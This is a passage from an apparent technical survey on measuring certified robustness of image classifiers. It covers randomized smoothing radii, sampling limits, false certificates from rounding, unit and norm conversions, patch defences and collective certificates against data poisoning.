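Their own recipe also comes first by this measure, with the highest certified accuracy of the seven methods at all ten radii from 0.25 to 2.5, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. It loses to Gaussian training only at radius 0, the one point where the envelope shows the cost to hard images. The recipe therefore does more than raise ACR, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field made real progress at large radii. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.75, certified accuracy rises from 4.8% with Gaussian training to 20.6% with CAT-RS and 23.0% with the recipe.

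Their second proposal, for when budgets differ, is to report the distribution of p_A itself. This gives, for every p from 0.5 to 1, the share of test images whose correct label has a probability of at least p. With 100,000 copies, the observed vote share is close to the true probability, and readers can work out certified accuracy for any smaller budget without running the model again.

Suppose someone wants to certify the recipe's model with σ = 1.0 at a radius of 0.5, using only 100 copies and 99% confidence. A search over p shows that an image needs a p_A of at least 0.81. In the distribution, 31.6% of images reach this, so that is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% at the full budget. Readers can also reverse the calculation to recover the distribution from a published curve if the original budget was large.

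If two models use the same σ and one has a larger share than the other at every p, it is better at every radius and every budget. The σ has to be the same because a model with less noise will usually have higher values of p_A, but each value gives a smaller radius. If neither model has a larger share at every p, the distribution doesn't rank them, which brings back the problem ACR was meant to solve. At σ = 0.5, the seven methods form 21 pairs. CAT-RS and an older method named SmoothMix are the only pair in which one method is at least as good as the other at all eight published radii where any method scores above zero. To rank the methods in the other 20 pairs, a reader has to decide which attack sizes matter.

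### ACR since the critique

Researchers have continued to use ACR. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, and train the classifier on the cases where this denoising goes most wrong. They report a record ACR of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. They use ACR because it measures robustness over the whole test set, while certified accuracy measures performance at one threshold. Zhai and colleagues gave a similar reason.

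Their MNIST results have the pattern that Sun and colleagues describe. At a radius of 1.25, the new method certifies up to 92.0% of digits, against 89.8% for the best earlier result. At 0.25, it certifies at most 95.4%, while MACER certifies 99.0%. Which method is better depends on the size of the attack, and the record ACR doesn't show this.

ACR can still add information when a paper reports certified accuracy only at very small radii. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tests Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the functions connecting their units, and reports certified accuracy only up to an L2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. On photographs of house numbers, two of the networks certify 91.9% and 92.1% of images at that radius, but their ACRs are 0.91 and 1.10. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 would have shown the difference more clearly, but the paper doesn't report it, so ACR is the only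 evidence about larger attacks.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) selects each method's noise level by the average certified radius, which it calls the area under the certified accuracy curve. It uses "ACR" instead to mean absolute certified accuracy, which is ordinary certified accuracy at a given radius.

Other papers compare methods radius by radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a noise level for each input so that one system can do well against both small and large attacks. Their method certifies 48.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 41.0% for the earlier method Multiscale, but at a radius of 2.0 it certifies 17.0% and Multiscale certifies 25.2%. They claim an advantage at most radii rather than overall.

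*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims the best certified accuracy at every radius and noise level in its main comparison. This claim doesn't rely on an average, but it depends on which methods the paper includes in the comparison. The paper reports 44.3% at a radius of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, and five of the seven methods that Sun and colleagues tested score higher at that radius, up to 48.3%.

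## How the certification procedure changes the score

Hammoudeh and Lowd list two results for a pixel-hiding defence that keeps 12 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image at a time. Its median certified robustness is 0 pixels with the original proof and 10 with a later one, while clean accuracy is almost the same. Certified accuracy and the median therefore depend on both the classifier and how researchers certified it, including the number of noisy copies, the proof, the choice of test images and the computer's arithmetic.

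### Estimating the vote share

The radius formula for Gaussian noise needs p_A, the probability that the base classifier returns the most common label under noise. To estimate it, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common label. They then classify N fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p_A, which has a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, of being too high. The certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹ of the lower bound. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

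The second step needs fresh copies because a label may lead in the first sample partly by luck, and reusing that sample would count the luck as evidence. If the first step picks the wrong label, that label will usually get less than half of the votes in the second step, and the input then goes without a certificate rather than getting a false one.

Using a lower bound makes the radii smaller, especially when N is small. Suppose the classifier assigns the correct label to 99% of all possible noisy copies, so the exact formula gives a radius of 2.33σ. With 100,000 copies, the procedure typically certifies about 2.29σ, and with 1,000 copies only about 1.98σ.

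### The largest radius that N copies can certify

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p_A. As with the constant classifier, N votes out of N prove only that p_A is at least α^(1/N), so no input can have a certified radius above

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For α = 0.001, the formula gives these limits:

| Noisy copies (N) | Proven vote share | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
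|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Certified accuracy curves for σ = 0.25 drop to zero before a radius of 1 because the procedure samples too few noisy copies of each image to certify that radius. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the classifier with this noise level certifies 25% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. The zero doesn't mean that attacks of size 1.0 would succeed. With about 218,000 copies, the same procedure could certify a radius of 1.0 for any image if the classifier gives every copy the same label.

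The limit can also reveal mistakes in published tables. In the summary of their ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 for the classifier with σ = 0.5, which has a clean accuracy of 57%. But with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no certified radius can exceed 1.91, and their detailed table lists 0% for that classifier at radius 2.0. The 19% belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.0, whose clean accuracy is only 44%.

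Lowering α takes far fewer extra copies than raising the limit. The limit depends on α only through ln(1/α)/N, so reducing the failure rate tenfold, to 0.0001, takes a third more copies if the limit is to stay the same.

The sampling budget hardly affects the median for the pixel-hiding defence, because the largest possible radius depends mainly on the share of fragments that an attacker can affect. Levine and Feizi normally used 10,000 copies and α = 0.05. When they certified MNIST and ImageNet again with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the medians didn't change. The radius is also a whole number of pixels, so a small change in the proven vote share often leaves it the same.

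### False certificates

Each lower bound has up to an α chance of being too high, so a test set of 10,000 inputs will have up to 10 such bounds on average when α is 0.001, and up to 500 when α is 0.05. Most of the resulting certificates will still be true, because the overestimate is usually tiny and the classifier is often more robust than the proof can establish. An overestimate changes certified accuracy at a radius r only if it raises an input's certified radius from below r to above r.

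Still, a few certificates may be false, so Cohen and colleagues call the measured share "approximate certified accuracy". They also derive a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. If the approximate figure is C on m test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true figure is at least

(C − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

For 500 ImageNet images, with α and ρ both 0.001, an approximate certified accuracy of 49% gives a lower bound of 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues consider the difference negligible and report the approximate figures. For 10,000 images, the correction is smaller, lowering 50% to 49.8%.

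The correction is large when the test set is small and α is high. With 400 images and α = ρ = 0.05, it lowers a certified accuracy of 50% to 44.3%, which could lower a median considerably. This is much less of a concern for Levine and Feizi's best ImageNet setting, because their second run used α = 0.001, which makes the correction only 0.7 points.

The certificate also applies to an ideal smoothed classifier, which returns the label that would win among infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A real program classifies a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and bring the leading label's share close to one half, so that the program abstains most of the time even though the certificate still holds. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the ideal classifier's accuracy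 under attack, and a program that uses few copies can fall below it.

### From 400 images to an interval for the median

The choice of test images usually affects the score more than the sampling of noisy copies does. With Levine and Feizi's 400 ImageNet images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.9 points either way.

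A researcher can convert an interval for certified accuracy into one for the median. The measured median is the radius at which the curve crosses 50%. If the true curve could be 4.9 points higher or lower, the true median could lie anywhere between the radii at which the measured curve crosses 54.9% and 45.1%. Sorting the 400 radii and taking the entries about 20 places either side of the middle gives the same interval.

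For the setting that keeps 1,000 pixels, the published curve is at 61% at 0 pixels, 50% at 16 and 30.5% at 33. Linear interpolation between these values gives an interval of roughly 9 to 20 pixels for the median. For the setting that keeps 2,000 pixels, the same method gives about 7 to 12, around a median of 11. This interval is narrower because the curve is steeper near the median, so a shift of 4.9 percentage points moves the median by fewer pixels.

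The two intervals overlap, so they don't show that the first setting has the higher median. But comparing the settings on the same 400 images would be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because an image that is hard for one setting is usually hard for the other. To make this comparison, researchers could redraw 400 images from the sample many times, with replacement, and record the difference between the two medians each time. With 10,000 test images, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and each median's interval is about a fifth as wide.

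### A better proof for the same defence

Levine and Feizi's proof requires the leading label to keep more than half of the votes after an attack. If the base classifier receives only 12 of an image's 1,024 pixels, the correct label often leads with less than half. Suppose "cat" gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 15%. The original proof can't certify this image at all. But altering ten pixels affects only about 11.2% of the fragments. Even if all those votes moved from "cat" to the runner-up, "cat" would still lead by 33.8% to 26.2%.

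Levine and Feizi describe this comparison with the runner-up but didn't use it in their experiments. It requires bounds on all the label probabilities at once, which makes each bound looser when there are many classes. The improved version of the defence has a proof that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe as tight, and images like this one probably account for much of its advantage. They list these CIFAR-10 results for the two proofs:

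| Pixels kept | Median, original proof | Median, improved proof | Accuracy, original proof | Accuracy, improved proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7 | 7 | 78.48% | 78.11% |
| 50 | 7 | 8 | 73.26% | 72.79% |
| 25 | 6 | 9 | 68.81% | 68.08% |
| 15 | 3 | 10 | 65.68% | 64.74% |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 63.93% | 62.91% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 53.20% | 51.84% |

The improved proof makes no difference to the median when 75 pixels are kept, but with 12 pixels it raises the median from 0 to 10, at a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. It also changes which setting looks best. A researcher using the original proof would keep 75 pixels, which gives the highest accuracy among the settings with a median of 7, whereas the improved proof gives the highest median when 15 pixels or fewer are kept.

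The choice of procedure can reverse the ranking of two defences. On MNIST, Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble has a best median of 9 with ordinary voting. That is higher than the pixel-hiding defence's 8 with its original proof, but lower than its 10 with the improved proof. With the two-round voting rule, the ensemble's best median rises to 12, which puts it ahead again. The two-round rule can change the ensemble's answers as well as its certificates, but it needs no retraining. A fair comparison uses the best proof available for each defence.

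### Between the certificate and the attack

A tight proof gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify, but the classifier may be much more robust than that. Cohen and colleagues give examples of this and of classifiers whose certified radius is exact. If the base classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, and an attack just beyond it succeeds.

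At the opposite extreme, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true robustness, even when the input is a single number. Suppose the noise has σ = 1 and the base classifier returns "dog" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "cat" everywhere else. At an input of 0, it returns "cat" for about 54% of the noisy copies, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction puts fewer copies in the "dog" interval and increases the majority for "cat", so no attack of any size can change the answer. Cohen and colleagues can make the certified radius as small as they like by narrowing the gap between the votes, while the true robustness remains infinite.

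On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's certified median is 8 pixels and their attack median is 31, a gap that is hard to interpret. The improved proof doesn't reduce it, since Hammoudeh and Lowd also report a certified median of 8 for the same setting, with 45 pixels kept. Certifying more at this setting would require information beyond the vote shares, such as how the base classifier responds when particular pixels change.

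The attack may also be far from the best possible. It used only the classifier's outputs, and Levine and Feizi took the best result from ten random starts for each image. An attack designed for this defence might need fewer than 31 pixels. However, abstentions counted as successes, so the correct label may still have been narrowly ahead for some of the attacked images. The ideal classifier never abstains over a narrow lead, so the same attack might have needed slightly more pixels against it.

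Comparing one classifier's certificate with another's attack result is misleading, because a certificate gives a lower bound on robustness and an attack gives an upper bound. The same attack needed a median of 31 pixels against the defended classifier and 9 against an undefended network. This is good evidence that the defence helps against attacks of this kind, though not proof that it helps against stronger ones. Comparing the undefended network's 9 with the defended classifier's certified median of 8 could wrongly suggest that hiding pixels achieves nothing.

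### Radii without a valid proof

Every radius discussed so far has been a valid lower bound, apart from a small, known failure rate. Without a valid proof, a radius can be too large by any amount, and readers can't detect this from the median or certified accuracy.

Choosing the noise level σ separately for each input and then applying the usual formula invalidates the proof. The formula compares the votes at the original and attacked inputs under the same σ, but an attacker's change to the input can also change σ.

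Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and returns "dog" in an interval 0.025 wide, centred 0.5 away from the original input, and "cat" everywhere else. With σ = 1, the classifier returns "cat" for over 99% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius above 2.3. But if the system picks σ = 0.005 for an input at the centre of that interval, the classifier returns "dog" for almost 99% of that input's copies. An attack of size 0.5 then succeeds, although it is well inside the radius the formula gave.

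To make such a system sound, its designers have to prove that σ stays the same within the certified radius. They can do this by smoothing the rule that chooses σ, certifying a radius for its choice, and reporting the smaller of that radius and the one certified for the prediction.

*RRISE* trains a model to predict the radius, which avoids classifying thousands of noisy copies of each input. The prediction may help in choosing which inputs to certify fully, but it isn't a certificate. Summary scores are a poor check on such a model because its errors can cancel out. If it overestimates half of the radii and underestimates the others by similar amounts, the predicted median may be almost exactly right even though half of the guarantees are unsupported.

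### Rounding errors

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round most results to about 7 or 16 significant digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that this rounding can invalidate certificates. For a classifier with a flat boundary, the certified radius should equal the distance to the boundary, but rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large. They moved each input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring representable points.

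On randomly generated classifiers of this kind, the search found an adversarial example within the computed radius about half the time. Part of this success came from rounding in the attack's own length. When Jin and colleagues counted only attacks whose true length was certainly within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5%.

They also tested a neural network verifier that should never certify an unsafe distance. They found adversarial examples for 9,671 MNIST images and checked whether the verifier would certify each image as safe up to the distance of its adversarial example. It wrongly certified 1,531 images (16%). Their attacks on randomized smoothing succeeded on up to 21% of MNIST images, although α was only 0.1%.

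These results matter more for the guarantee than for the score. In one of the MNIST examples, the error is in the thirteenth decimal place of the radius, far too small to change a published median. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably restore the guarantee, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the radius and still found successful attacks on classifiers they had constructed.

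The repair replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that is certain to contain the exact value, and reports the lower end of the resulting interval for the radius. This change reduced the success rate on the randomly generated classifiers to zero.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows how to make rounding errors in randomized smoothing large. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits retain traces of the original value, which a base classifier can detect. In the paper's example, the classifier subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the noisy value. Essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test, compared with only 46% of noisy copies of 0.

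The smoothed classifier returns 1 for the input 210/255 and 0 for the input 0. These inputs are 0.82 apart, but with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255. The certificate is wrong because that radius includes 0. The proof assumes that the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap heavily. They do in exact arithmetic, but after rounding, two nearby images with thousands of pixel values may have almost no noisy copies in common.

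Voráček and Hein used this trick to build a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they had grouped into two classes. Its median certified robustness would be at least 3, even though every one of these images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Voráček and Hein warn that a company that knew the test images in advance could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network. The combined system would behave normally on other images and have excellent but false certificates on the test set.

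Their repair rounds each noisy pixel to one of a fixed set of levels before the network receives it. It draws these levels directly, using random whole numbers and precisely calculated probabilities, to avoid errors in generating the noise. In the example above, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

The repair hardly changes the scores of ordinary networks. Certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the standard and repaired procedures across four noise levels and nine radii, and the repaired one sometimes scored higher. Published scores for honestly trained networks are therefore probably close to correct. But as Voráček and Hein note, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the standard procedure is safe.

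The repair takes almost no extra time if researchers generate one set of noise and reuse it for every image (9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, up from 9.82). With fresh noise for each image, the repaired procedure took 31.7 seconds. Reusing noise leaves each certificate's failure rate the same, but false certificates may occur together. Cohen and colleagues' correction for approximate certified accuracy no longer applies, because it assumes independent noise for each image.

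Hiding pixels avoids the rounding problem that comes with adding noise. A fragment with no altered pixels is identical to the same fragment of the original image, as the proof requires. For ensembles that count votes, the radius calculation uses only whole numbers, so it involves no rounding.

### Certification time

None of the measures includes the time it takes to certify an input. Hammoudeh and Lowd timed both defences on the same desktop computer, each at the setting that gave its best median robustness. The improved pixel-hiding defence took 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and their ensemble took 7.3 milliseconds. The pixel-hiding defence classifies 100,000 fragments of each image, while the ensemble runs each of its 115 members once.

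Slow certification also makes the other measures less precise, because it limits the number of test images. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, or about 15 hours for the 500 they used. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 images would have taken 64 days on one graphics processor. With a tenth as many noisy copies, researchers could certify ten times as many images in the same time. The largest possible radius would fall from 3.81σ to 3.20σ, but the standard error from the choice of images would shrink by about two thirds.

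A deployed system doesn't always need a certificate with its answer. Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but it was right on 65% of images, compared with 69% using 10,000 copies. An ensemble that counts votes has no such trade-off, because the same votes determine both the label and the radius.

But ensembles take longer to train. Training Hammoudeh and Lowd's 115 members one after another on a single computer took about ten times as long as training the pixel-hiding classifier. They report that one member can train in as little as a minute, so the whole ensemble would take about two hours. At that speed, the ensemble would make up for its longer training after certifying roughly 1,200 images.

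## When certified radii do not measure the same thing

Readers can compare the median certified radii of two defences directly only if the radii are in the same unit, apply to the same attacker and come from the same data. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. A short calculation can sometimes correct the comparison, but in other cases no conversion exists.

### Pixels, colour channels and training examples

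Levine and Feizi compare their median of 16 on ImageNet with a median of 1 for a method published in the same year by Lee and colleagues, which replaces most pixel values with random ones instead of hiding them. The two medians are in different units. Levine and Feizi count a pixel once, whether the attacker alters one of its three colour channels or all of them. Lee and colleagues count each channel separately, so their median image is certified only against a change to one channel of one pixel.

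An attacker who alters 16 channels touches at most 16 pixels, so a radius of 16 pixels is also a radius of at least 16 channels. But altering one pixel can change three channels, so a radius of 1 channel converts to 0 pixels. The medians therefore compare as at least 16 to 1 in channels and 16 to 0 in pixels, and the published figures make the weaker method look better than it is. MNIST images have only one channel, so the medians there, 8 and 4, need no conversion.

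Levine and Feizi also explain the gap with a calculation that uses channels for both methods. An ImageNet image has 150,528 channel values. To certify a change to one of them when the right label gets 59.6% of the votes, Lee and colleagues' method can keep about 10% of the values and hiding can keep 9.6%. However, a classifier that receives random replacements can't distinguish them from the original values. If all images were equally likely, each noisy copy would carry about 51,000 bits of information about the original image, and each fragment with hidden values about 116,000.

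In data poisoning, the unit depends on the type of attack. Levine and Feizi give these medians for MNIST:

| Parts | General defence (insertions or removals) | Defence against changed labels (labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 448 | 485 |
| 3,000 | 509 | 645 |

Changing a label counts as two edits in the middle column, a removal and an insertion, but as one in the last. With 1,200 parts, the 448 edits in the middle column therefore cover only 224 changed labels, so the specialised defence is more than twice as good, although its figure in the table is only 8% higher.

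This conversion understates the general defence's robustness to label changes, though. The defence assigns each image to a part by the sum of its pixel values, so a relabelled image stays in the same part and affects only one vote. With the same vote gap, the defence therefore withstands 448 changed labels. If the assignment rule also used the label, 224 would be the right figure. To convert the median, a reader needs to know how the defence works as well as the unit of the median.

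A certificate with a small radius can also cover an attack that alters many pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 41.0% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to 25 pixels, and note that this covers 1.25 million altered pixels, because the attacker may change the same 25 positions in all 50,000 training images. But the certificate does not cover an attacker who alters just 26 pixels, each at a different position in a different image. The certified radius is therefore 25, and 1.25 million is the size of the largest attack it covers.

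Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast their figure with an earlier defence that covers the equivalent of three arbitrarily altered pixels across the training and test data. The fair comparison is 25 to 3 for pixels that the attacker can place anywhere. The earlier defence uses L2 distance, so unlike the newer one, it also covers very faint changes to every pixel.

The same certified count can be a different share of the data on different datasets. Levine and Feizi's general defence has a median of 9 insertions or removals of training images on CIFAR-10 and 20 on a set of German traffic signs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and the traffic signs have about 900, so 9 is 0.2% of a class and 20 is about 2%. The traffic-sign median is therefore roughly twice as large in images but twelve times as large as a share of a class. Radii counted in pixels of a test image vary in the same way, since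 16 pixels is 0.03% of an ImageNet image and 8 pixels is 1% of an MNIST digit.

A radius of 2 also means little without knowledge of the dataset, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. All the other examples in the dataset might lie within that distance of the input, or none might.

### Converting between norms

Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's d values by at most ε. The L2 length of the whole change is then at most ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers every such attack if

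ε ≤ R / √d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For ImageNet, the square root of the number of values is about 388, so an L2 radius of 1.0 guarantees only two thirds of a step. Raising every value by one step, which a person would not notice, is an L2 change of about 1.5.

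Converting from L∞ to L2 also shrinks the guarantee. An L∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put the whole L2 change into one value. A defence therefore tends to look worse in a norm it was not designed for. A converted radius is a valid lower bound, but it is unfair to rank it against the radius of a defence designed for that norm.

The loss is smaller when the attacker controls few features. Li divides by only √14, or 3.7, for an intruder who controls 14 features of network traffic. Even so, the larger shifts in Li's attack model, 0.15 and 0.30 per feature, require L2 radii of 0.56 and 1.12 on that dataset. The median radii on Li's two main datasets range from 0.45 to 0.96, so the method certifies fewer than half of the inputs against the largest shift.

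A defender can also certify several norms at once. The L1 length of a change is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the values. It is never smaller than the L2 length, so a certified L2 radius is also a certified L1 radius of the same size. In one of Nandi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, Gaussian noise alone therefore gives an average certified radius of 0.742 in both norms. They then certify each image a second time with uniform noise, which works better against L1 attacks. If both certifications return the same label, the combined classifier keeps the larger radius for each norm. If one abstains, it uses the other, and if the labels differ, it abstains.

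This raised the L1 average to 0.783 and left the L2 average at 0.742, while clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.3%. With more noise, the L1 average rose from 0.769 to 0.823. However, the combined radius guarantees slightly less than an ordinary one, because it rules out a wrong label but doesn't prevent the classifier from abstaining. An attack inside the larger radius but outside the smaller one might change one version's label, and the classifier would then abstain because the two versions disagree.

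For some attacks, no conversion is useful. Slightly rotating a photograph changes most of its pixels by large amounts, although the picture looks almost the same. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates based on these distances are unlikely to cover such changes.

### What the attacker can reach

Radii with the same unit can still assume different attackers. The table compares four of Levine and Feizi's and Hammoudeh and Lowd's defences.

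| Defence | One unit of radius | Covers changes to the test input? | Covers changed training labels? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel hiding | One pixel of the test image | Yes | No | Chosen confidence level |
| Ensemble divided by feature | One feature, in the test input and every training example | Yes | Not in its main version | Full |
| Ensemble divided by training example | One example inserted or removed | No | Yes | Full |
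| Ensemble divided by training label | One changed label | No | Yes | Full |

A 10-pixel radius from the ensemble divided by feature covers everything that a 10-pixel radius from pixel hiding covers, and more. The ensemble therefore has the stronger guarantee for the median input if its median is at least as high. If its median is lower, as with ordinary voting on MNIST (9 against 10), neither guarantee contains the other, and the choice depends on whether an attacker could reach the training data.

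Defences that divide the training data by rows are harder to compare with those that divide it by features. An attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt a feature in every row of a table. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that defences which count rows typically withstand changes to less than 1% of them, and that changing a single feature of the test input can defeat these defences. But an attacker who adds a few rows with arbitrary contents can alter every feature at once, which exceeds any radius counted in features. No conversion between rows and features would make their median radii comparable.

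### The shape of a patch

Some defences gain robustness by assuming that the attacker's pixels form a single patch. Derandomized smoothing, a variant of pixel hiding, shows the base classifier one region of the image at a time and takes a vote over all the regions. A compact patch touches few regions, so the defence can certify larger attacks. The number of regions is small, so it doesn't need random sampling.

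Hammoudeh and Lowd compared defences on CIFAR-10 against all eight rectangles of 24 pixels, from 1 × 24 to 24 × 1, and against a 5 × 5 square. The table gives certified accuracy, with 180 members in the ensemble.

| Defence | Worst 24-pixel shape | Best 24-pixel shape | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 0% | 72.68% | 57.69% |
| BagCert (another patch defence) | 43.11% | 60.17% | 59.95% |
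| Ensemble divided by feature | 41.60% | 41.60% | 40.95% |
| Pixel hiding, improved proof | 37.31% | 37.31% | 36.43% |

The range for derandomized smoothing is so wide because the number of regions a patch touches depends on its shape. Suppose each region is a vertical band 4 pixels wide, with 32 possible positions. A patch 1 pixel wide and 24 tall touches 4 of the 32 bands. Turned on its side, the same patch touches 27, so many that even a unanimous vote can't certify the image.

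The ensemble and pixel hiding each score the same for every shape because their certificates cover any 24 pixels, including scattered ones. Both patch defences are clearly better if the defender knows that the patch will be a square, but derandomized smoothing guarantees nothing if the attacker can choose the shape.

BagCert's worst score across the eight shapes, 43.11%, is 1.5 points above the ensemble's 41.60%, but that doesn't prove it better against an attacker who chooses a shape for each image. An image is certified against that attacker only if it is certified for all eight shapes, and different images may fail for different shapes. The share of images certified for all eight is therefore at most 43.11% and could be below 41.60%. The ensemble's certificate also covers several patches at once and tampering with the training data.

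### One poisoned training set for every input

Certified accuracy is too pessimistic for poisoning because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned training set for each test input. A single poisoned training set may not be able to cause all the errors it counts.

For example, suppose an ensemble of six members classifies two images, and ties go to the correct label. Members 1, 2 and 3 label image A correctly. Of the other three, two agree on a wrong label and one chooses a different wrong label. For image B the roles are reversed, so members 4, 5 and 6 are correct. An attacker who can corrupt only one member can make the ensemble mislabel A by choosing member 1, 2 or 3, or B by choosing 4, 5 or 6, but not both. Neither image has a certificate against this attack, so certified accuracy is 0%, yet the ensemble will still label at least one of them correctly. Wang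 and colleagues describe the same possibility, with a certified accuracy of 0% and a guaranteed accuracy of 50%.

A collective certificate bounds the damage that one attack can do to the whole test set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute it for ensembles whose members train on different samples of the data. They search for the single set of changes that overturns the most correct predictions. If a test set of M inputs has C correct predictions and one attack can overturn at most A of them, the guaranteed accuracy is

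(C − A) / M.

Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker who changes any part of a member's training data controls that member's votes completely. Their result is exact under this assumption.

The search can take a lot of computation. With 50 separate parts, an attacker who makes one insertion or removal can corrupt any one of 50 members, and these cases are easy to check. With ten changes, there are about 10 billion combinations. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each group, and add up the damage. The result is still a valid lower bound on accuracy, because it lets the attacker corrupt different members for each group. Larger groups bring the bound closer to the exact answer, and groups of one input give ordinary certified accuracy.

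Wang and colleagues measured the difference for one insertion or removal on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for the original ensemble of 50 members and for their improved version, in which each image helps train 32 of the 1,600 members.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed, separate attacks | Guaranteed, one shared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% |
| Improved | 70.44% | 68.92% | 69.34% |

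Assuming that all inputs face the same attack raises the original ensemble's guarantee by only 0.94 points. But the attack had seemed able to remove 2.30 points of accuracy, so about two fifths of that damage was impossible. The improved ensemble's lead also shrinks, from 1.07 points when each input faces its own attack to 0.55 when all inputs face the same one. On MNIST, the two kinds of certificate gave the same results.

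The gains can be much larger when the attacker controls more of the training data, reaching 17 points in Lai and colleagues' results.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies the same idea to networks that classify linked items. The attacker must choose one set of altered labels for the whole test set, and the calculation becomes harder as the test set grows.

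*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends collective certificates to models that generate text. Each word or word fragment in the output is a separate prediction, but all the predictions depend on the same training data. The certificate finds the worst way for an attacker to divide a fixed number of changes among the parts of the training set. Like Wang and colleagues' proof, it accounts for how each member already votes.

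A collective certificate doesn't give each input its own radius, so there are no individual radii to take the median of. The threshold form of the median still works, as the largest attack size at which guaranteed accuracy under a shared attack is at least 50%. It can't be lower than the ordinary median. The ordinary radii are still the right measure for an attacker who cares only about changing the answer for one particular input, such as one person's photograph.

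### Inputs that may already be altered

Researchers measure certified accuracy and median certified robustness on clean inputs, but a deployed classifier may receive inputs that an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues stress that an altered input can also have a certificate, and that the nearest input with a different label may then be the original.

But the size of the radius is still informative. If an attack of length s changed the label, the original input lies at distance s and has a different label, so the certified radius of the altered input must be less than s. Now suppose the attacker can't make changes larger than r and the received input has a certified radius of at least r. The original input is then within that radius, so it would get the same label. The certificate therefore proves that no attack within the assumed limit changed the label, though it can't show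 whether an attack took place.

This rule requires larger radii on clean inputs. With Gaussian smoothing, an attack of size s can reduce the certified radius by up to s (apart from sampling error). An input is therefore sure to keep a radius of r after an attack of size r only if its original radius was at least 2r. In Sun and colleagues' results for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 57.6% at a radius of 0.25 and 45.7% at 0.50. Against attacks of size up to 0.25, the classifier therefore guarantees the right label for 57.6% of inputs, but both the right label and a certified radius of at least 0.25 for only 45.7%.

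Zhou and colleagues measure the equivalent for patches in their 2026 work on MRCert. An image may arrive with one patch, and its certificate has to cover a second one anywhere else. Round-trip certified accuracy is the share of clean images that the defence labels correctly and for which it is certain to issue a certificate both on the clean image and on every version with one patch. These are the results for ImageNet:

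| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Not possible |
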